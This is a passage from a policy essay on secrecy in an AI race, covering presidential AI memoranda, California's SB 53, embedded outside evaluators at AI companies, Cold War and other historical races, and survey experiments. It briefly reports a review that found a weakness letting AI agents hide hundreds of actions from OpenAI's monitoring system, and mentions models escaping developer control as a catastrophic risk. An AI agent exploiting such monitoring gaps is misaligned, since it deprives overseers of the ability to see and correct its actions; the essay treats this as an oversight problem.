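Biden put race reasoning in the public part. He warned that if the government failed to act with "responsible speed", it risked losing ground to strategic competitors, and that giving up the American lead would harm national security and erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide. He wrote that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend more than American developers could match without government support. He also acknowledged that badly protected AI systems could do unintended harm.

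The opening section mentions the annex in a single sentence. Biden disclosed that it existed and named one of its subjects, countering adversaries' use of AI against national security. In Gutmann and Thompson's terms, this made it a shallow secret. He also ordered officials to write a framework listing prohibited uses of AI and to publish as much of it as feasible.

Biden's arrangement is weaker on authority because he gave himself permission to keep the secret. The memorandum carried out an instruction in one of his own executive orders, and agency heads were to report to him each year on what they had done about the annex. Voters could still punish his party in the presidential election twelve days later, but they had only one sentence of information to judge by.

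In June 2026 Donald Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He stated the aim more bluntly, promising a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He also promised a new classified annex within 90 days to address "sensitive national security issues", which he did not name. He directed the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department to share their findings with allies as appropriate. The memorandum does not require anyone to report to Congress. Trump also does not state how much risk he would accept to win, or under what conditions he would slow down.

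Both presidents therefore met the easiest part of Thompson's standard by admitting that they were keeping secrets. Trump was at least as open as Biden about the aim, but he explained less about what he was hiding. Trump could end Biden's arrangement with one sentence because no legislature had voted on it.

### How little Congress knew about the atomic bomb

Franklin Roosevelt's government kept even the existence of the Manhattan Project secret. The project cost about $2 billion, and until early 1944 officials paid for it from funds whose purpose they did not have to explain to Congress. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders what the money was for, and a few senators learned the same in June. These legislators helped pass the funding under ordinary army headings, so nearly all the members of Congress who voted for the money did not know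 it was for a bomb.

Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, dropped an inquiry into one of the project's plants in 1943 because Stimson asked him to. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

Roosevelt's defenders can fairly say that a wartime Congress would have approved the project if he had asked, but Thompson rejected this kind of hypothetical consent, and it covers only the decision to begin. The original reason for building the bomb was fear that Germany would get one first. Members of Congress who had never heard of the project could not ask whether that reason still held once Germany was losing the war.

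Funding an AI race in the same way would be hard today. Rivals can see the data centres, and the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 published its report. Roosevelt hid the original project's aim, but Congress would probably debate the aim of an AI project in public if it took up the recommendation.

### Committees that hear in secret

Congress has since permitted secret briefings through a law that anyone can read. Under the National Security Act, the president must keep the intelligence committees of both houses informed about intelligence activities. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action, but he must give them his reasons for limiting the briefing. Members of both parties attend the briefings. In 1944, by contrast, Stimson chose whom to tell and when.

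However, the law does not cover most race reasoning. The committees can ask for an intelligence estimate of how fast Chinese laboratories are advancing, but they have no similar right to know why an American company shortened its safety tests. Sagar's objection also applies, since members depend on the executive to tell them what information exists. A president who omitted the best evidence against racing from a briefing could be fairly sure that no member would notice.

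### What California lets developers black out

The closest approach to Thompson's scheme in AI so far is a state law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are certain foreseeable dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

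Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and justify removing it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". They must also keep the full text for five years.

Suppose a company removes two pages about how it guards its model weights. It must explain the omission, perhaps by writing that it withheld security measures because they would help thieves. Readers could then ask whether the missing pages really concern security. If the published document falls short of the law, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company of this size.

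Other material never reaches the public. Developers report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Citizens cannot obtain either through a public records request. California's constitution required the legislators to justify this restriction in the law itself, and their one-sentence justification was that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

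This is nearly what Thompson asks for. An elected body voted openly on what to hide, named the people who would see it, and gave a reason that voters can dispute, though the reason is very general, as Sagar would have predicted. Oversight is also weaker for models that a company has not yet released, where a race might be most dangerous. The clause that lets officials pass reports to the Legislature covers safety incidents and warnings from employees, but does not mention the summaries of internal risk.

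SB 53 doesn't require a developer to explain why it is racing, what it believes about its rivals or how much danger it accepts to stay ahead. Those reasons could still come out when a large developer materially changes its framework, because it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If it weakened a safeguard because a Chinese competitor was catching up, it would have to give a reason for the change. Inventing one would be legally risky, because the law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

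The law largely does not cover the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company could therefore have to account to Californians for its commercial models but not for its Pentagon work.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered a different arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their conclusions. In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The public would still not see the underlying material, but outside evaluators would have seen it and could report on it.

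The details of the promises were harder to agree on. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

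Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. This improves on SB 53, under which the company that makes a redaction also explains it.

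Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

An earlier review at OpenAI shows why the right to comment on redactions matters. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks there in July and August 2026. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose the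 redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether anything important was missing.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, says that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements are welcome but fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

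Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters for race reasoning because a company's real reasons for hurrying are more likely to come up in conversation than in a training record. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had shortened a test because of a competitor, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could not publish the claim without other evidence. It could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

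Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. But bank inspectors answer to a public authority, while Anthropic itself chose METR. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the whole system is voluntary. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

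Embedded evaluators can help the public judge whether a company's secrets are reasonable, and they might notice if its conduct contradicts its stated reasons for racing. But they cannot approve secrecy on the public's behalf, because the public did not appoint them.

### A two-year rule for estimates of rivals

A government could come closer to Thompson's standard by asking permission to keep one kind of secret. Suppose Congress, after an open debate, lets the government withhold its estimates of rivals' progress in AI for two years, on the following terms.

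| | Who sees it at once | Who sees it after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of racing | Everyone | Everyone |
| Risks the government accepts | Everyone | Everyone |
| Conditions for slowing down | Everyone | Everyone |
| Estimates of rivals' progress | A committee of both parties | Everyone |
| Spies and intercepts behind the estimates | The same committee | The same committee |

Suppose that in January 2027 the intelligence agencies conclude that the best Chinese laboratory is four months behind and gaining. The committee reads the estimate, while the government tells the public why it wants to stay ahead, what chance of disaster it will tolerate and what would make it stop.

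The government has two good reasons to withhold the estimate. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals who discover that they are level in a decisive race take less care, so publishing an estimate that shows a small gap could be dangerous. An estimate may also reveal how the government obtained it. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) mentions the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before Pearl Harbor. If they had published what they learned, Japan could have changed its codes and cut off their access. But Chinen adds that a source is worth protecting only as far as its information is valuable and policymakers use it. The government would have much less reason to protect the source of an estimate based on published Chinese research.

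Publishing only reassuring estimates would defeat the purpose of secrecy, because Beijing could draw conclusions from the missing ones. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington considers the race close. If Washington withholds its estimate whenever the race is close and publishes it otherwise, its silence raises that chance to 100%. If it also withholds one reassuring estimate in four, silence still raises the chance to 80%. Washington would have to withhold every estimate to keep Beijing from learning anything from its silence. The law would therefore have to cover reassuring estimates too, although the government could privately tell American laboratories that they had time to be careful.

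The rule has a serious weakness, because an estimate of a rival's progress is also a premise of the argument for racing. Chinen recalls Gutmann and Thompson's discussion of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The George W. Bush administration argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to terrorists who had attacked the United States. Both claims proved false. Americans had heard the war's aim and the main reasons for it but could not check the evidence. Voters who hear that America must race because China is close behind would be in much the same position.

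Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the government to publish its main conclusion each year while withholding the size of the gap. The government would have to say whether its analysts think China is racing towards superintelligence, how confident they are and whether any agency disagrees. Committee members from the opposition could add a short statement on whether the secret evidence supports the public argument. China specialists and the Chinese government could then challenge the conclusion. This would tell Beijing something about American beliefs, but Beijing would already know most of it from the published aim.

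Two years may also be too long. Anthropic hoped in May 2026 for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, so two years of secrecy could last as long as the lead it was meant to protect. It could also keep an estimate from voters until after an election. An estimate from January 2027 would come out in January 2029, two months after Americans had chosen a president and a new House of Representatives. With an 18-month limit, they could read it in July 2028, before they voted.

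The law should also say who can extend the limit. Sagar describes a 2005 case in which a citizen sued for the release of intelligence budgets. The judge held that the citizen's belief that release would be harmless did not matter, because Congress had entrusted that decision to the director of central intelligence. If Congress let the president decide when an AI estimate was safe to publish, courts would probably defer to the president too. Requiring a new public vote for each extension would be safer.

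Publishing the reasoning after the decisions were over would still be useful. Chinen argues that secrecy lets a government make citizens bear the harm from inaccurate information without having to answer for it. Under the two-year rule, anyone could compare old estimates with what Chinese laboratories later released. If the agencies had repeatedly exaggerated China's progress, voters would have reason to doubt the next warning. But this record would not exist for the first two years, when the government might make its most important decisions.

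### A company has no voters

Congress can authorise government secrets, but no electorate chose Amodei or Altman. Shareholders can replace a chief executive, but they profit if the company wins. Customers can go elsewhere, but that does not protect them from a catastrophe the company causes. A company that publishes its secrecy policy is open about having one, but it is still the company that gives itself permission to keep secrets.

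The best answer is for legislators to set the terms of secrecy, as California's did for redactions. They could extend SB 53 to require large developers to publish their aims, the risks they accept and the conditions under which they would slow down. Companies could still hide training methods and the abilities of unreleased models, if they described and justified what they hid. The authority for secrecy would then come from legislators, whom voters can remove, and evaluators could check whether each secret fell within the rules.

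This answer is incomplete because the danger crosses borders. Californians elect the Legislature, but an accident in San Francisco could kill people in Ohio or Shanghai. Congress could represent people in Ohio, but no legislature represents everyone an American company might endanger. People abroad would have no vote on what the company keeps secret, but they could at least read its reasons and object to them if those reasons were public.

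### What announcing a secret tells a rival

Second-order publicity requires a government to admit that it is hiding something, and the admission could alarm a rival. A Chinese planner who learns that American race plans have a classified annex may assume that the worst plans are in the annex.

How much he should infer depends on how often governments with nothing alarming to hide make the same announcement. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington has a secret crash programme to build superintelligence, and that a government with such a programme would always announce a classified annex. If 80% of governments without a programme would announce one too, the announcement raises Beijing's estimate only to 24%. If only 25% of them would, the estimate rises to 50%. In Game A, Beijing races once it puts the chance of American racing above 1/3. If it counts only a crash programme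 as racing, it would hold back in the first case and race in the second.

Routine secrecy is therefore less provocative than unusual secrecy. Biden and Trump both announced classified annexes to their AI memoranda, which otherwise differ a good deal, so Beijing can't conclude much from an annex alone. It would have more reason to worry if Washington suddenly classified things it used to publish. Physics journals' wartime silence about uranium was a similar clue. A government that wants to keep some race information secret should write the rule before it has anything especially alarming to hide, and apply it on a fixed schedule.

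Keeping the annex's existence secret would not be much safer than admitting it, because Chinese officials already assume that the Pentagon has classified AI plans. Admitting it mainly helps voters, who can ask their representatives to read the annex only if they know it exists.

### Telling an aim from a detail

Citizens most need to judge the aim of racing, because racing puts them at risk. As with the unmarked police cars, a government can much more easily defend hiding details, such as an estimate or a data centre's location, than hiding why it wants to win.

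Officials could get around this by describing the aim vaguely and calling everything else a detail. Trump's "enduring" advantage might mean staying a year ahead or ensuring that China can never build advanced AI. Americans could reasonably support the first and reject the second, which would give Beijing far more reason to resist. Officials' actual purpose is therefore part of the aim. A workable test is whether the missing information would change a reasonable citizen's mind about accepting the risk. The number of chips in a particular building rarely would, but it would matter a great deal if the government tolerated a 10% chance of catastrophe when people thought it tolerated 1%.

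Conditions for slowing down are harder to classify. Suppose Washington would stop racing if China let inspectors into its ten largest data centres, but hopes to get them into thirty. If it publishes the number ten, Beijing will not offer more. Washington could instead announce that it will slow down in return for inspections, and tell only the committee the minimum it would accept. Citizens would then know of a way to end the race, and Beijing would know what to offer, but not how little would be enough.

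Even so, a president might secretly set minimum terms that China could never meet and keep describing his offer as generous. The committee would need the right to say publicly that the secret terms did not match the public ones. Chinen argues that democratic principles help people ask the right questions about secrecy but do not always give definite answers. For example, publishing the minimum terms of a negotiation might prevent citizens from getting a better agreement, but hiding them might conceal that the government never wanted an agreement.

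### If the secret gets out early

An estimate meant to stay secret for two years may come out sooner. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone leaks or steals it, it has about a 74% chance of staying secret for six months and only a 29% chance of staying secret for two years. The 5% figure is invented, but the example suggests that a government should not rely on a long delay to prevent a disaster.

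A leak does less damage when the aim is already public. If a newspaper printed the January 2027 estimate, Beijing would learn that American analysts thought China was four months behind. It would already know from the public statement that Washington wanted to stay ahead and what risks it would take. If the government had also hidden its aim, the leak might have revealed all of this at once.

If Chinese hackers copied the estimate and nobody published it, Beijing would know what American analysts believed but American voters would not. In that respect, theft by a rival is worse than a leak to the press. After such a theft, secrecy would protect officials from criticism at home without keeping anything from the rival. The law should therefore end the secrecy once the government concludes that a rival has the estimate. Intelligence agencies would object that publication would reveal that they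 had detected the theft. The committee could give them a few weeks to deal with the hackers before releasing the estimate.

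## What past races and experiments show

Rivals have usually been watching a government's factories, test ranges and budgets for years before it explains why it wants to win a race. The explanation can make the race worse only if it tells them something they had not already learned from the government's actions. History seldom allows a clean test of this. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, note that shifts of power between states are rare and that leaders' words usually accompany actions, so nobody can observe the effect of the words alone. Hindsight also biases the record, because historians write about the announcements that started a race and seldom about the ones no rival answered.

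### Khrushchev's missiles

In November 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told journalists that a factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. He had been making similar claims since 1957, but he was bluffing. In the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles ready to fire, while the United States had about 40. Khrushchev hoped that a reputation for strength would win him concessions over Berlin and let him cut his expensive army.

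Many Americans believed him. Early in 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap", and within months of taking office he sped up production of the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine. By 1965 the United States had more than 800 intercontinental missiles on land, and well over 1,000 long-range missiles including those on submarines.

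The dates make it doubtful that Khrushchev talked his country into a race it was bound to lose. By September 1961 the United States had used satellite photographs to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, yet Kennedy kept building missiles. The air force wanted them and Congress was willing to pay for them. James Lewis, in an essay for the Washington research institute CEPA, says that people who declare an arms race are usually pressing for more spending, criticising whoever is in office or appealing for measures to reduce the risks. As a candidate, Kennedy pressed for more spending and criticised the administration in office.

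Secrecy also prolonged the belief in a missile gap. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no sign of a Soviet crash programme, but he could not cite them without admitting to the flights. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviets were planning. McNamara was defending his own record, but his account fits the dates better than the story about the boasts does. If Khrushchev had been candid, he would have said that he had four missiles and could not yet afford many more. That might have calmed the Americans, but he would have lost his leverage over Berlin.

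In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said openly in a speech that the United States was far ahead, hoping to deter Khrushchev from moving against Berlin. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, which would have narrowed the gap quickly and cheaply. He also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and resented the American missiles in Turkey, so the speech may have had little to do with his decision. Even so, the episode seems hard to reconcile with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that openness makes a lopsided race safer. Their model does not allow the side that is behind to take a dangerous short cut outside the race.

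Lewis points out that people could tell who was ahead in earlier arms races by counting battleships or missiles, whereas AI has no such simple measure. Satellite photographs disproved Khrushchev's claims, but they can't show what an unreleased AI model can do, so a false boast about AI might frighten rivals for longer.

### Sputnik and the announcements before it

The United States and the Soviet Union both announced in the summer of 1955 that they intended to launch satellites, and few Americans were alarmed. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency reported a successful test of an intercontinental missile, but many Western commentators doubted it. The Soviet Union then demonstrated its capability on 4 October 1957 by putting Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The doubts faded once anyone with a shortwave radio could hear it passing overhead.

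Within a year of the Soviet satellite launch, the Defense Department had set up a new research agency, later known as DARPA, and Congress had created NASA and voted about $1 billion for education, much of it for science, mathematics and foreign languages. The Soviet aim had already been public for two years when the satellite went up, so the launch itself must have prompted most of this response.

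Still, the earlier statements shaped how Americans interpreted the launch. The satellite itself was harmless, but people were frightened because a rocket that could lift it might also carry a warhead across an ocean, as Moscow had claimed in August. An executive's essay about winning the AI race could have a similar delayed effect. Officials in Beijing might ignore it when it appears and remember it when the executive's company releases a startling model.

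Some of the American spending would have come anyway. The United States had been building an intercontinental missile as a top priority since 1955. Eisenhower tried to calm the public after Sputnik, but Senate Democrats and the armed services had good reasons of their own to sound alarmed.

### Japan announces a new kind of computer

In October 1981 Japan's trade and industry ministry invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and told them about its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop computers that could draw inferences and understand ordinary language. The organisers said they were starting the project because Japan had a reputation for copying other countries' technology and wanted to contribute research of its own. They also said foreigners were welcome to take part.

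Britain and the United States responded with their own programmes. The British government, which had sent a delegation to Tokyo, launched the Alvey programme in 1983 with £350 million over five years, more than half of it public money. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and planned to spend about $1 billion over a decade. American computer and chip companies formed a joint research venture, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures. The Japanese government spent roughly $400 million on the project that prompted these responses.

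This is the best historical case for the view that openly stating the reasons for a race makes it worse. The Japanese machine did not exist in 1981, so foreign governments could not have been responding to its performance. Japan's friendly reasons did not stop them from treating the project as a challenge. But they could also respond to Japan's success in memory chips. Japanese companies had just captured much of the world market, and many Americans thought computers would be next. Domestic interests mattered too. British computer scientists had been short of money since their government cut AI research in the 1970s, and DARPA managers already had plans that needed funding. Japan gave both groups a persuasive argument for more money.

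The project ended in 1992 without the commercial success that foreigners had feared. When the ministry followed it with another ten-year computing programme, Washington showed little alarm. By then Japan's economy had stalled. The two announcements were similar, so the responses probably differed because of what Japanese companies had been doing in the years before each one.

The race over the Fifth Generation was also fairly harmless. It intensified in the sense that governments spent more than they otherwise would have, but there were no safety tests to skip. A rival that responds to an AI announcement by hiring more researchers does much less damage than one that releases untested systems.

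### What the physics journals left out

In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see whether anyone abroad had followed up on his work. Two years earlier, he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. He found no response to the discovery, and he saw that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

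Flyorov correctly inferred from the lack of American papers on fission that a secret project existed. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers so that Germany could not use them. Their silence gave them away only because they had published so much before. It did not show Flyorov that the project's founders were afraid of Germany, and from Moscow the project could easily have looked like a plan to dominate everyone.

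Stalin's government authorised new uranium research in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge early the next year. Flyorov's letter about the silence in the journals may have helped, but Soviet agents in London had already sent home a British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible. Moscow did not make the bomb an overriding priority until August 1945, after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima. The silence was a real clue but probably changed little, because Moscow already had better information from its spies and Hiroshima later gave it a stronger motive.

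Withholding the details may still have been worthwhile because it kept useful information from Germany, even though a careful reader could tell that physicists were hiding something. At Leo Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi withheld his measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result from impure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the choice of heavy water delayed them, and cost also influenced that choice.

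### South Africa's unannounced bombs

The strongest historical case for secrecy comes from South Africa. Its white minority government began a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and built six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, and in 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, and by then no neighbouring country had tried to build its own in response.

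The secrecy was incomplete. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to use the site. After that, many governments suspected that South Africa had a bomb or soon would. South African planners also intended to reveal the bomb if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country. They would first tell Western governments privately, hoping to get help, and if that failed, they would announce the bomb or test one.

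Poverty explains why South Africa's neighbours did not build nuclear weapons at least as well as their ignorance of its programme does. Angola and Mozambique were fighting civil wars and could not have built a bomb whatever South Africa had said about its own. The Soviet Union, which armed South Africa's opponents, already had tens of thousands of warheads and had little need for more to counter South Africa's six. Secrecy may have prevented some extra hostility, but no rival was in a position to race.

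Secrecy also kept South Africa's own people from objecting to the bombs. A small circle of ministers and officials decided to build them without the knowledge of the white voters who had elected the government or the Black majority, who had no vote. De Klerk may have found it easier to give up weapons that the public did not know about, but a more hawkish president could also have kept them in secret.

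A government could not easily copy this approach for AI. South Africa hid a few bombs that it never meant to use or sell, whereas AI companies pay for their data centres by selling their models to the public.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can put many people in the same situation and vary one thing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The points awarded each round also favoured Unsafe.

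| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

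Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe will tie and get 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once, he wins by half a step. His risk of a setback is 10%, so he can expect about 99 points, while his rival gets 8.6. If he chooses Unsafe every time, he has a 10% chance of keeping his winnings and can expect about 12 points. Against a careful rival, then, a player does best with a tiny lead, which the rival can erase by choosing Unsafe once.

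The main analysis covered 338 players in 172 pairs, who chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The results supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players who liked to gamble to take more risks in the race, but found no such link. They later added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. One caption in the paper reverses this last difference, but the averages clearly show that the 10% group chose Unsafe more often.

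Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Their main estimates imply that a player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 65 to 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. Because they looked for this pattern after their predictions had failed, it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. It is also weaker in the type of regression they had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start. In that regression, if the player had just chosen Safe himself, the increase is from 50% to about 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

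The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Just after both players chose Safe, being one step further behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out how each player began. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

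If real developers behave like these players, a company that visibly skips its safety tests will encourage its competitors to skip theirs, whatever the companies say. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. When it was 10%, the most successful strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. A company following the first strategy would gain by announcing it, since its rival would then know that the company would respond to caution with caution. The experiment didn't test this, because its players had no way to announce anything.

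In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players always saw each other's moves, risks and positions but never heard each other's reasons. The experiment therefore cannot show whether hiding progress would have made players more careful, or whether explaining their reasons would have made them less careful. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The players were mostly young people, 44% of them South African, competing for a few pounds.

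### Words compared with deeds

Powers and Strange did separate the effects of words from those of actions, though they studied foreign aid. In the summer of 2021, they surveyed 813 people who worked at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups. A few months earlier, they had surveyed 551 volunteers from the American public. Everyone read about an unnamed country that was not a democracy and would probably be much more powerful in 25 years.

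Half the respondents read that the country's aid programme followed international good practice, and the other half read that it mostly benefited local elites and shut out other donors. Separately, half read that the country's leaders said in speeches that they were satisfied with how powerful countries run the world's main economic institutions, and the other half read that they said they were dissatisfied and demanded more power. The table shows the change, in percentage points, that each kind of bad news produced.

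| | Bad aid, experts | Bad aid, public | Dissatisfied speeches, experts | Dissatisfied speeches, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the country a threat to US security | +26.7 | +16.9 | +6.4 | +9.2 |
| Expects it to change world rules in ways that hurt the US | +27.2 | +18.9 | +14.5 | +18.1 |
| Would allow it more influence | −24.1 | −15.4 | about −2 | about −1 |

The country's actions affected the experts' judgments of whether it was a threat about four times as much as its speeches did. The speeches did more to change what both groups expected the country to do later, which makes sense because a speech is a better guide to plans than to present conduct. But the speeches had no detectable effect on whether respondents would give the country more influence, which was the only question about what the United States should do.

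The effect of the speeches also depended on the country's behaviour. When its aid programme was good, dissatisfied speeches raised the share of experts who called it a threat by 14.9 percentage points. When the programme was bad, about 56% called it a threat whether its leaders sounded satisfied or not.

Chinese officials may read American conduct on AI in a similar way. If they regard the chip controls as hostile, a frank speech about beating China would probably alarm them only a little more, and a promise of restraint would probably do little to calm them. Words would matter more if Washington relaxed the controls, because a president who did so while still declaring that he must win could lose much of the goodwill he had gained.

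The experiment may understate what alarming words can do, however, because complaining about influence at the World Bank is much milder than announcing a race to superintelligence. Powers and Strange studied Americans judging a rising power, and Chinese officials judging an established one may reason differently. The experts in their study are closer to government than most survey respondents, but they advise on policy and seldom decide it.

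Listeners' feelings also affect how they interpret what they hear. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries around China. Respondents imagined a crisis between China and their own country and judged how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down. People who disliked China thought it more determined, and dislike predicted respondents' answers about as well as their views of Chinese power did.

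This is only a correlation, and people may dislike China because they think it will never compromise. But it suggests that a statement of American resolve would make the strongest impression on the Chinese officials who already trust America least. Actions can also be interpreted in different ways. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles into the sea around the island. Chubb and colleagues note that some observers took this as proof that Beijing would fight, while others concluded that it would not carry out its threats.

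### What a Chinese audience demands of its leaders

Race talk might also influence Beijing through Chinese public opinion. An American speech could anger Chinese citizens and lead them to expect a response from leaders who would prefer to hold back. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of pressure with two survey experiments in China and a comparison of opinion around US naval patrols in the South China Sea. They found that incidents people saw as provocative increased the pressure on the Chinese government to respond or face disapproval.

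They stress that leaders help create this pressure themselves. A leader who publicly denounces a foreign provocation, whether real, exaggerated or long past, faces more disapproval if he then takes no tough action. Chinese leaders can therefore limit the domestic effect of an American executive's essay by ignoring it. If they denounce it to rally support, they may commit themselves to a response they would otherwise have avoided.

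Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe had earlier found that Chinese leaders have some flexibility. In two survey experiments for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), they tested how official language changes Chinese citizens' approval of their government in territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out, and of officials who justified restraint by promising future success.

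The Chinese government could use both methods on AI. Officials could answer an American boast with a vague promise that China will not fall behind, or tell the public that patience will pay off, without ordering more chips. A belligerent Chinese reply to American race talk is therefore poor evidence that China has sped up. The government would find it harder to back down if it publicly set a date for overtaking the United States.

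Provocation also occurs outside China. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that threats and the use of force made people on the receiving side more determined, and more tentative evidence that this effect comes from concern for honour, vengeance and reputation. A statement that humiliates a rival may therefore do harm even if the rival learns nothing from it about the danger they face. "We must stay ahead because an accident would be catastrophic" and "China must lose" could describe the same policy, but the second is much more likely to wound someone's pride.

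All these experiments deal with threats, military incidents or territory. Chinese citizens learn about lost islands at school, but many may not care which country has the better language model. The experiments also measure public approval, while a small group of party leaders sets AI policy. Those leaders watch public opinion, but they can censor a provocative speech before most citizens hear of it.

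### What race messages do to Americans

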